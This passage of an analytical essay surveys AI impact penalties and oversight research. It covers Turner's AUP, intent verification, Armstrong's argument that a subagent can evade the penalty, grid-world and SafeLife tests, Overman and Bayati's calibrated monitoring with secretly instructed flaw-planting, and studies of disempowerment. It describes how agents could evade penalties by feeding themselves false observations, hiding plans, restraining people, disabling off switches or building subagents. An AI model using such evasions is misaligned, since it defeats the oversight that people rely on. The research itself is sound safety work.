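Oberman proves that a higher ε never increases the guaranteed value for any u. The proof assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person could have done, and that the person's own plan ignores the advice. The second assumption is strong, because a driver who hears an unusual recommendation might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, whereas in the model she can only obey or do what she would have done anyway.

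One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if it guarantees at least as much for every utility function. This definition is as strict as Turner's rule and has the same difficulty with mixed results. In Oberman's example, a rich person cannot leave the house and a poor person can travel freely. Neither has more power in this sense, because each can do something the other can't. If the rows of the earlier table were guaranteed values, the accelerator would rank above the AI being off, but the adviser would not, because it loses a single point on the hairstyle goal.

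To get one number, Oberman uses the person's original utility function:

loss = V(the person alone at the start) − E[V(the person with the AI)].

This avoids assigning probabilities to goals, but an assessor has to know what the person originally wanted. Oberman leaves changes in people's wants to later work. The comparison also keeps the person's unaided skill at its original level, even though a driver who always follows directions may forget how to find her own way.

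### Beliefs about the AI's aims

None of these formulas contains a term for the AI's aims, though Oberman uses the AI's reward to predict its behaviour. In one example, an AI rewarded for approval in each round never encourages reliance if the session lasts fifteen rounds, but does if it lasts sixteen. The AI's reward and the session's length explain why ε rises, but the driver's guaranteed value depends on ε and would fall by the same amount if ε had risen for some other reason.

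People's beliefs about an AI's aims can still affect its impact. Suppose someone can score 50 on her goal by working alone, and 90 with the resentful AI's help while she trusts it. If she learns of its resentment from a leaked memo and stops consulting it, she scores 50 again, and its impact under Turner's definition falls from +40 to 0.

The memo could have the opposite effect on the value she can guarantee. Suppose it reduces the share of advice she follows from 60% to 10%, and the worst advice is worth 0. In a single round, her guaranteed value rises from 0.4 × 50 = 20 to 0.9 × 50 = 45 because she is less exposed to bad advice, even though she also loses useful help. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization*, the memo would make no difference, because the person already expects the worst action that the robot has not ruled out. In the 2026 version, it would matter only if the model of human behaviour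 included a reaction to such news.

If a measure counts what people achieve, an AI can improve its score by being trusted, whether or not it deserves to be. Heitzig and Potham foresee a related problem, that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make cooperation harder. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts.

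Making commitments is a more honest way for the robot to help people plan. Heitzig and Potham consider a perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out, and whose goals do not depend on whether the robot commits itself. They prove that a robot that fully maximises their measure loses nothing, and usually gains, by committing in advance to the policy it would otherwise have found best. The person can then plan around the robot's behaviour without knowing its aims.

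## Where the agent's own goal enters the measure

An agent that maximises its task reward minus an impact penalty can raise its total by doing the task better or by reducing the penalty. It can sometimes reduce the penalty without changing its real influence. Alex Turner tried to prevent this in 2018 and again in 2020, both times by using the agent's own goal. Whether this brought intention into the measure depends on what "the agent's own goal" means.

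### Objective, intention and purpose

The stated objective is the formula the designers write. The actual intention is whatever the agent acts to bring about, which the designers may not know. The purpose of the task is the designers' reason for wanting the work done.

Suppose a company gives a robot 1 point for every box that reaches the far wall, because a van collects boxes there each morning. During training a lamp always stood by that wall, and the robot learned to push boxes towards the lamp instead. Nobody notices the difference while the lamp and the van's collection point stay where they are. If someone moves the lamp away from the wall, the robot pushes the boxes to the lamp's new position and earns nothing under the stated objective. If the van starts using another door, a robot that does pursue the stated objective earns every point but leaves the boxes in the wrong place.

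On AXRP, Turner described designers as starting from a partial goal, so the stated objective leaves out part of their purpose and may also differ from what they intended. Turner's early posts treated a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. He now considers that a misconception and has added a warning to those posts.

### Intent verification

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced attainable utility preservation, Turner listed several ways people had found that an agent could get around the penalty. An agent might build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and feeds it observations that keep its auxiliary values level, while it pursues its task without limit. It might set events in motion early to cancel a penalty it expects later. It might delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. Or, if it expects people to react strongly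 to its plan, it might restrain them or hide the plan from them.

Turner noticed that these tricks do nothing for the task. An agent that simply wants to reach a goal takes only actions that bring the goal closer than doing nothing would. He turned this into a rule called intent verification, under which an action a passes in state s only if

Q(s, a) > Q(s, ∅).

Here Q is how well the agent could satisfy its own stated objective over the rest of its working period after taking that action, and ∅ again means doing nothing. An action that fails receives a penalty of 1.01. The objective runs from 0 to 1, so a plan containing such an action scores at most 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the agent does better by doing nothing.

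For example, suppose a delivery robot can still score 0.80 on its objective if it idles for a moment. Pushing the next box raises the score to 0.81, so the push passes. Stopping to put up a screen to hide a scratched floor from the owner lowers the score to 0.79, so that action fails.

Despite its name, the rule uses the agent's stated objective, not its actual intention. Suppose the hurried robot and the robot built to destroy vases have the same stated objective of making a delivery. If they smash a vase on the direct path, both pass, because smashing it speeds up the delivery. The destroyer fails only if it detours to reach a vase elsewhere. The rule can still fail the same-policy test, because two robots that move identically under different stated objectives may get different verdicts.

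The rule doesn't use the purpose of the task either. A robot going to the store for groceries gets no closer to them by shutting the front door behind it, so a strict version of the rwould forbid this even though the owner wants the door shut. The example also counts against Turner's suspicion that unwanted offsetting differs from an ordinary plan in failing to advance the goal. He conceded that his rule might be too strict, but preferred that to its being too lax.

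It also matters how finely the designers divide up the agent's actions. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as one action, the agent could hide a trick inside a useful errand. For such cases, Turner suggested letting the agent follow only the plan that would best achieve its objective if there were no penalty, and stopping it when the plan's impact becomes too large.

### Objections to the rule

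A commenter, Ofer, argued that intent verification would block nearly everything useful. Q assumes that after the current action the agent does whatever is best for its objective. For a capable agent told to make paperclips, that may be seizing control of as many resources as possible. Suppose the agent could make 1,000 paperclips by idling for one step and then seizing control, and that making one by hand takes five actions.

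| Next action | Paperclips attainable afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | |
| Start bending a wire | 1,000 | Fails |
| Finish a wire that is nearly bent | 1,001 | Passes |
| Take a step towards seizing control | 1,010 | Passes |

Starting on the wire fails the check because the agent would drop the wire to seize control. The step towards control passes the check, but the impact penalty is supposed to stop it. If both safeguards work, the agent never starts making a paperclip.

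Turner replied that false alarms could be fixed by tuning, and that stopping the bad behaviour had seemed harder. Ofer answered by describing a filter that accepts actions at random. Its operator can make it strict enough to block every harmful action, but no setting makes it useful. Another commenter agreed that all the difficulty might lie in making the rule lenient enough. Turner wondered whether an agent could keep repeating the harmless opening moves of its best plan, but called the idea speculative.

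Tuning alone doesn't seem enough to answer Ofer's objection. The rule evaluates each small step by what an unrestrained maximiser would do next, even though the penalty exists to prevent the agent from acting like one.

Another commenter worried about tricks that advance the goal only slightly. Building a second machine that does one small useful job might pass because it brings the goal closer, even if the machine's main use is to get round the penalty. Turner thought such a trick would probably help less than the most helpful action available. That is a reason to prefer his stricter version, in which the agent may follow only the best plan.

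### A penalty on reaching one's own goal more easily

Turner's 2018 post also mentions the simpler possibility of using the agent's own objective as the only auxiliary goal. He summed it up as "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility". In *Reframing Impact* he made this his main proposal for very capable agents.

His reason was that auxiliary goals can differ from the agent's real goal. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. An agent might become far better at making widgets, and gain a great deal of power over people, while some trick kept its measured ability to stay switched on exactly constant. If the formula includes the agent's own objective, the agent can't exploit this difference, because any improvement in its ability to make widgets changes the measure.

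After several corrections, Turner arrived at

penalty(s, a) = λ × max(E[V(state after a)] − E[V(state after ∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

V is the most the agent could achieve for its stated objective from a given state, and λ is the weight. The measure counts only gains in this ability. It leaves out the reward an action earns immediately, so that the agent can still do its job. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that leaving it out is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.

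A factory robot has ten days left, and its machine makes 10 widgets a day. It can spend one day on an upgrade that doubles the output.

| Today's action | Widgets today | Most widgets attainable from tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 160 |
| Make widgets | 10 | 160 |
| Upgrade the machine | 0 | 180 |

Q(s, ∅) is 160 because it assumes an upgrade tomorrow, followed by eight days at 20 widgets a day. V(s) is 180, so the denominator is 20. Making widgets carries no penalty, and upgrading carries a penalty of λ × 20/20 = λ. The robot makes 100 widgets if it never upgrades and 180 if it upgrades today, so it does not upgrade the machine when λ is above 80.

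If λ is 50, the widget robot does upgrade. Suppose another robot in its place earns 1 point for each day it works at the machine, whatever the work is, and happens to follow the same policy, upgrading today and making widgets afterwards. The most it can earn from tomorrow onwards is 9 points whatever it does today, so its penalty for the upgrade is 0, while the widget robot's is 50. The two robots make the same movements and have the same effect on everybody in the factory, so the measure fails the same-policy test.

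The difference in scores comes from the stated objectives. A third robot with the widget objective would also get 50 for the same upgrade, even if it had acquired a different, hidden aim in training. The score therefore depends on the objective the designers wrote, whatever the robot actually intends.

Turner preferred this version because he conjectured that an agent with the wrong goal would cause people catastrophic harm mainly by taking power, and that it would take power to reach its goal. A penalty on becoming better able to reach the goal removes that motive. The designers also don't have to choose a list of auxiliary goals, because they already have the objective.

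Krakovna objected strongly to using the agent's own goal. Designers need an impact penalty because the stated objective is a poor guide to what people want, so that objective is an odd choice for measuring what people might lose. Random auxiliary goals would at least cover some of the outcomes people care about. She imagined an AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The measure would penalize the AI for reading a biology textbook, which makes it better at the task, but not for letting a virus escape that could kill most of the people on Earth, if the pandemic didn't help it design viruses.

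Turner accepted that his version was unsuitable for ordinary side effects and defended it only for superintelligent agents, where he expected the pursuit of power to be the main danger. Krakovna was not convinced by this narrower defense, because pandemics and accidental nuclear war do not require anyone to take over the world. If his conjecture is false, the penalty can miss the worst outcomes.

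Rohin Shah doubted that the idea was clear. He asked how an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but will lose his job if he increases production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could mend a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or buy steel with fewer defects. He also said he had no idea what the rule would mean for curing cancer.

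Turner's formula gives a poor answer for the broken machine. It penalizes the repair as well as the upgrade, because fixing the machine today leaves the robot able to make more widgets from tomorrow than idling does. To treat the two differently, someone would have to specify the factory's intended capacity, which is part of the task's purpose. Turner later agreed that his equations did not work as well as he would have liked, though he still thought the underlying idea was sound.

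### The argument from second agents

Stuart Armstrong made the most persistent objection to these penalties. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), he argued that an agent that can create a second agent can keep its measured impact low while its real influence grows.

Suppose one of the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation is to open a safe. A robot that learns the combination becomes more able to open the safe and receives a penalty. If it instead builds a machine that knows the combination but takes no orders from anyone, the robot is no more able to open the safe than before, so it avoids that penalty. This works only if the robot gives up control of the machine. Otherwise it could order the machine to open the safe, and the machine's abilities would count as the robot's own.

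Armstrong thinks the underlying problem is that an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. For example, a robot that jams its own steering can roll past the safe without becoming more able to open it. Building a second agent is just a very flexible way to arrange such restrictions.

How much protection survives depends on the baseline and on what the measure compares.

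| What the measure penalises | With the stepwise inaction baseline | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, described without reference to the agent | Evaded | Still works |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Evaded | Still works |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Evaded | Mostly evaded |

Under the stepwise baseline, the first agent can permanently stop acting once the second is running. Its latest action is then the same as the inaction it is compared with, so the penalty is 0 whatever the second agent does. Only building the second agent could be penalized, and Armstrong describes ways to avoid that too.

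The inaction baseline works better because it stays fixed. The first agent must still keep its abilities from falling, which preserves much of what relative reachability was meant to protect. But the limit on gaining power becomes weaker, because the second agent may acquire the power to open the safe as long as it doesn't open it. Armstrong concludes that his argument damages attainable utility preservation much more than relative reachability, since the main point of attainable utility preservation was to limit power.

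His worked examples are small grid worlds with one or two goals, and he grants that a long list of auxiliary goals would impose many more constraints. He expects a capable agent to manage them anyway. The agent only has to bring the penalty below what it would be if it did the work itself, not to zero.

### Replies to Armstrong

Turner claimed in 2018 that his measure would assign about as much impact to creating a powerful successor as to being one, because it doesn't take blame into account. That holds only if the successor changes what the first agent can achieve, and Armstrong designed his examples so that the successor doesn't.

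The version based on the agent's own objective looked like a better defence. Turner asked why an agent would build a machine that limited the agent's ability to reach its own goal. Armstrong replied that the machine could pursue the same goal on the agent's behalf, and that the agent could time the work so that pausing and continuing had equal expected value. Turner largely agreed. He noted that this problem had remained after all his other improvements, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder than the rest.

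Intent verification helps only partly. Building a second machine that pursues the stated objective may pass, because it brings that objective closer. The rule might flag the extra work of restricting the machine to keep the impact score low, but if the agent builds and restricts the machine in a single action, there is no separate step to flag.

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the problem was that the penalty cannot distinguish people from machines the agent has made. He compared it to a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on the son's age and much else, and he expected a robust measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner called responsibility a red herring and thought the underlying solution was simple.

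The obvious repair would be to add the second machine's abilities to the agent's own, but designers would first have to define what counts as a second machine. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the agent sets rolling. Nobody would ask what the boulder could achieve if it had a different goal, because its momentum determines where it goes. A machine's program determines where it goes in much the same way. Designers could instead count only things that the agent made in order to escape the penalty, but that rule would require knowing the agent's actual intention, which neither of Turner's formulas contains.

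Non-obstruction doesn't need such a rule. It measures people's abilities instead of the agent's, so it counts any loss the second machine causes people.

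## What experiments and studies of deployed systems show

Researchers can test an impact penalty by training one agent with it and another without it, then comparing the damage each causes. They usually do this in simulations, where they can run the same situation twice, once with the agent acting and once with it doing nothing. Researchers who study AI systems in everyday use with real people cannot rerun events this way.

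### Five small worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five grid worlds, each with a different hazard. In three of them, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, or disable its off switch. The other two checked whether the penalty itself would cause harmful behavior. In one, the agent could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, and in the other it could block a pallet on its way to a person.

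The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers also kept a score hidden from the agent, which subtracted 2 points if it did the damage. An agent that completed its task but wedged the crate therefore scored 1 − 2 = −1, less than if it had stood still. The impact penalty used thirty randomly generated auxiliary goals, so nobody had told the agent that crates or people mattered.

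| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
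| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

*To pass the off-switch test, the agent must leave the switch alone, even though it then shuts down before finishing its task.*

Every agent with a penalty spared the crate and the person, while the agent without one spared neither. It was harder to keep agents from disabling the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of the 250 points if it were shut down.

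Full AUP avoided this mistake by forecasting nine steps ahead, far enough to include the shutdown. It could look that far ahead because the researchers gave it a perfect model of its world. The version without a model had to learn by trial and error, and it disabled the switch. The versions that counted only losses failed because staying on doesn't reduce the agent's abilities.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and counted gains as well as losses, and they did not conclude from the table that random goals work better than reachable states.

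They also found that a designer could apparently start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent became useful, without first reaching a dangerous setting. Armstrong and Levinstein had doubted that this would be safe for a powerful AI. The result is only weak evidence against their doubt, because each of these worlds contains a single hazard and the agent can act for at most twenty steps.

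The future-task method also needs a default course of action for its imaginary second agent, which is easy to specify in a grid world. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, an agent with no current task can do no better than follow the default course itself, so it has no reason to interfere. But they take the default as given and leave the choice of one to later work, acknowledging that in many settings the right choice may not be obvious.

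### Green cells in the Game of Life

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much larger test world and wrote that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones, but nothing for green cells, which stand for the surroundings it should leave alone.

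Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. Increasing that number was the only auxiliary goal, because with billions of possible states the agent could not have learned thirty arbitrary goals. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how well it could pursue that goal. It then trained on its real task, with the penalty, for 3.9 million steps.

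| Task | Side effects, compared with the same learner without a penalty | Reward, compared with the same learner without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, although the agent had no information about what green cells meant to anyone. In the third task, it also increased the average episode length from 472 steps to about 780.

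An agent trained with a cruder penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent changes it, so counting all changes is almost the same as counting damage. In the fourth task, where yellow cells keep appearing, this agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

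Surprisingly, the penalty raised the reward in two of the tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have guided the agent's learning by chance, although such guidance normally requires knowledge of the task. If so, the penalty might not raise the reward with a different task or learning algorithm. They were also surprised by the results with four and eight auxiliary goals, because adding goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds.

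Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels the agent had to handle, though AUP still did less damage than the ordinary learner. The main comparison tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, so it gives little evidence of how the agents would behave in unfamiliar places. The penalty also doesn't prevent harmful mistakes during training, which would matter for a robot learning on a real ward.

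None of these tests required anyone to find out what an agent was trying to do. The penalty contained no human values, but the score used to measure its success depended on somebody's decision that green cells mattered.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The penalty weight was still something the researchers had to tune. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adjust it while the agent is working. They also replace the auxiliary goals with any set of reviewers that can give an action a score, such as smaller language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

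U(s, a) − λ × Σ over i of | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |.

Here U is the agent's own estimate of how useful action a would be, qᵢ is the score from reviewer i, and a₀ is a cautious fallback action. After each choice, the weight changes by

next λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the choice was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the violation rate people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.10 and η is 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and a safe choice lowers it by 0.03. One violation in every ten choices therefore keeps λ steady.

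Suppose a harmful action looks 0.6 better to the agent than the fallback, and the reviewers' scores for the two actions differ by 0.2 in total. The agent gives up the harmful action once the weight λ reaches 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the reviewers give both actions the same scores, no value of λ will make the agent give up the harmful action.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the violation rate that holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ = 3 is always enough to make the agent take the fallback, and λ starts at 0 with the settings above, the violation rate over the first 300 choices cannot exceed 10% + (3/0.3 + 1)/300, or about 13.7%. The excess over 10% shrinks as the agent makes more choices. The proof assumes that the fallback never causes a violation and that the system learns of each violation when it happens. A bounded delay in learning of violations adds only a temporary error.

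The experiment tested the method on 300 real problem reports from software projects. For each report, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three candidate fixes with different amounts of effort. When writing the most thorough fix, the model had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to plant a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed each fix. Each copy saw four randomly chosen files from the project and was not told what kind of flaw to look for. The fallback was the lowest-effort fix.

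| Target rate of flawed fixes | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, but with a 5% target, the system's solve rate was about half what it was without oversight. It was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if the system had always taken the fallback. A fix counted as solving a problem if it passed the project's tests, so some of the successful fixes may also have contained planted flaws.

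The method adapted well when the researchers raised the share of secretly instructed attempts from 20% to 80% partway through a run. After the increase, the rate of flawed fixes was 6.1%, against a target of 5%. A rival method, which rejected fixes by majority vote, let through 18.2%.

The reviewers judged the fixes without seeing the agent's instructions, so an honest agent that wrote the same flawed fix by mistake would have received the same penalty, apart from random variation between reviews. Adjusting λ, however, required knowing which choices were flawed. The researchers knew because they had planted the instructions themselves. In normal use, someone would have to find the flaws. If inspectors always missed half of them, a system aiming for 5% flawed choices would settle at about 10%.

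Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent does harm when it enters a cell that contains animals. When both methods did harm on about 22% to 23% of steps, their adjustable method earned a reward of 70 and fixed-weight AUP earned 62.

In a shorter comparison of 70 steps per season, the adjustable method harmed 61 animals in summer and 55 in winter, for a total of 116. Fixed AUP harmed 88 in summer and 19 in winter, for a total of 107. Overman and Bayati defend the winter result on the grounds that each cell held fewer animals and the agent explored more. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so the method controlled how often harm happened but not how many animals were harmed. Overman and Bayati say their approach is not well suited to very rare catastrophes,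 the cases that led many researchers to study impact.

### Choosing a fallback when nothing counts as inaction

In a grid world, the agent can do nothing by staying where it is. Overman and Bayati's other main test used text adventure games, which give the player about five options at each point, none of which is to do nothing. As the fallback, they used the option with the fewest ethical violations. A language model counted the violations in thirteen categories, including stealing, deception and intending harm.

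With oversight set to a target of 10%, the agent's rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, and its average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another game, the rate fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the reward from 435 to 332.

These results are encouraging for the calibration method but are not evidence for a neutral impact measure. The fallback was the least unethical option available, so the agent's behavior was no longer being compared with what would have happened without the agent. One of the thirteen headings also refers to intention, so two options with identical consequences could get different counts if only one involved meaning to hurt somebody.

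The fallback in the software test was also a working attempt at the same job, rather than inaction. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing it, with a target of 10% flawed fixes, and got between 9.8% and 11.1%. The controller can evidently reach its target with several fallbacks. This result doesn't establish which fallback to use in an ambulance control room, where doing nothing means sending no ambulances.

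The main weakness of the experimental evidence is that grid worlds are very different from the settings where agents are deployed. In the simulations, the researchers know every rule and can calculate exactly what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that answers emails or manages a warehouse works among people who have made plans around it, so if it suddenly stops acting, that has effects too. We can't tell from a low score in a grid world how to count those effects.

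### Control lost by a bystander

AUP measures what the agent itself can do, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured what happened to a person the agent was not trying to help. They simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander sharing a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and training rewards the assistant only for helping the user.

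The measure is empowerment, meaning how much a person's actions influence where they end up a few steps later. In symbols,

E = I(A; S),

where A is the person's actions, S is the later state, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. Suppose a bystander in a doorway is equally likely to step left or right. If the two steps lead to different places, her position reveals which she chose, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant has put a box on each side, she stays where she is whatever she tries, and her empowerment is 0.

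Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving less weight to later steps, and define the loss as

loss = total with a reference assistant − total with the trained assistant.

The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In training, one version of each assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, and the other learned to help the user reach the goal it inferred they had. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

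| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Training had the clearest effect among assistants that could move any box, where the two versions differed far more than chance would explain. For assistants limited to nearby boxes, the differences could easily have been chance.

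The percentages count any loss above zero, however small, so they do not measure how much control the bystanders lost. Several of the figures are close to 50%, which is about what an assistant would score if it raised a bystander's empowerment as often as it lowered it. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence that an assistant tends to reduce a bystander's empowerment.

The results also depend on the reference assistant, which moves at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. A random assistant would presumably move the box eventually. If the comparison were with no assistant, the trained one would not have disempowered the bystander, who was trapped from the start.

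The definition of empowerment refers to how the trained assistant behaves, but the estimate assumes that everyone else moves at random over the next few steps. The estimate therefore captures the positions and obstacles the assistant has created better than it captures how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

The measure doesn't refer to the assistant's aims, so it passes the same-policy test. But to explain the 96%, Yang and colleagues had to ask what the assistant had learned to do. It froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. They suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The version that increased the user's empowerment already modeled her movements as random, so it had less to gain by freezing her.

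That explanation is a hypothesis, even though the researchers wrote the assistant's reward and could observe everything it did. The loss was easier to establish, and knowing about it would be enough for a hospital to decide whether to use such an assistant on its wards. An engineer trying to repair the assistant would also want to know whether the explanation was right.

Yang and colleagues tried to stop the assistant from disempowering the bystander by rewarding it for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward, and there is no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

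The simulated bystander plans her route by a fixed method and never learns to avoid the assistant. A real bystander might walk round it, complain, or leave the building. The study therefore shows that an assistant can take control from someone without aiming to, but it does not estimate how often that happens to real people.

### Conversations with an assistant in use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that no person had to read them.

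Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone who wants to protect a forest asks an assistant to draft a comment for a public consultation, then sends a draft that does not express their view. They count as disempowered even though they could still write another. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is not disempowered. The concept therefore differs from attainable utility.

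Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe for each kind of distortion. The potential for false beliefs was severe, for example, if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgements and actions, the grade depended largely on how much the user had handed over to Claude.

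The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

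The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found that people had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 of the 1.5 million. In another 0.018%, about 270, people had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they note that people may not notice such a change or return to report it.

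The grading did not require knowing what Claude was trying to do. A reply that confirmed a delusion would get the same grade whether Claude was seeking approval or had made an honest mistake. Only the users' intentions affected the sample, through the screening for malicious aims.

But the study does not compare people's lives with and without Claude. Suppose 1,000 people act on a false belief after an assistant confirms it, and 900 of them would have acted on it anyway. The assistant changed what only 100 of them did, but all 1,000 transcripts might look the same. Expressions of regret give a little evidence of what users would otherwise have done, as when a user wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

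The rates are also less certain than they appear. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one severity level of human graders' ratings more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts moderate and severe as agreement. When the true rate is very low, even rare false positives can account for much of the measured rate. If the model wrongly found adopted false beliefs in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, those errors would make up about two fifths of the 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low because many cases leave no trace, but they warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

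Asking users whether they were satisfied would not solve the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where people had acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own, probably because many already regretted it.

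In the same sample, the potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the mix of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

The high ratings might suggest that training had taught Claude to seek approval at its users' expense. The researchers tested part of this idea with a preference model, a system that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the unselected ones. This does not clearly support an approval-seeking motive, but it does not rule one out, because a model's aims can differ from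 what its training rewarded.

Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, in which researchers would give an assistant to some people and not to others, then compare how the two groups fared. This could supply the missing comparison without establishing what the assistant intends. The paper cites two randomised trials of the psychological effects of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. But such trials measure average effects, so, like a trial of the risky treatment, they could miss harm to some people that benefits to others cancel out.
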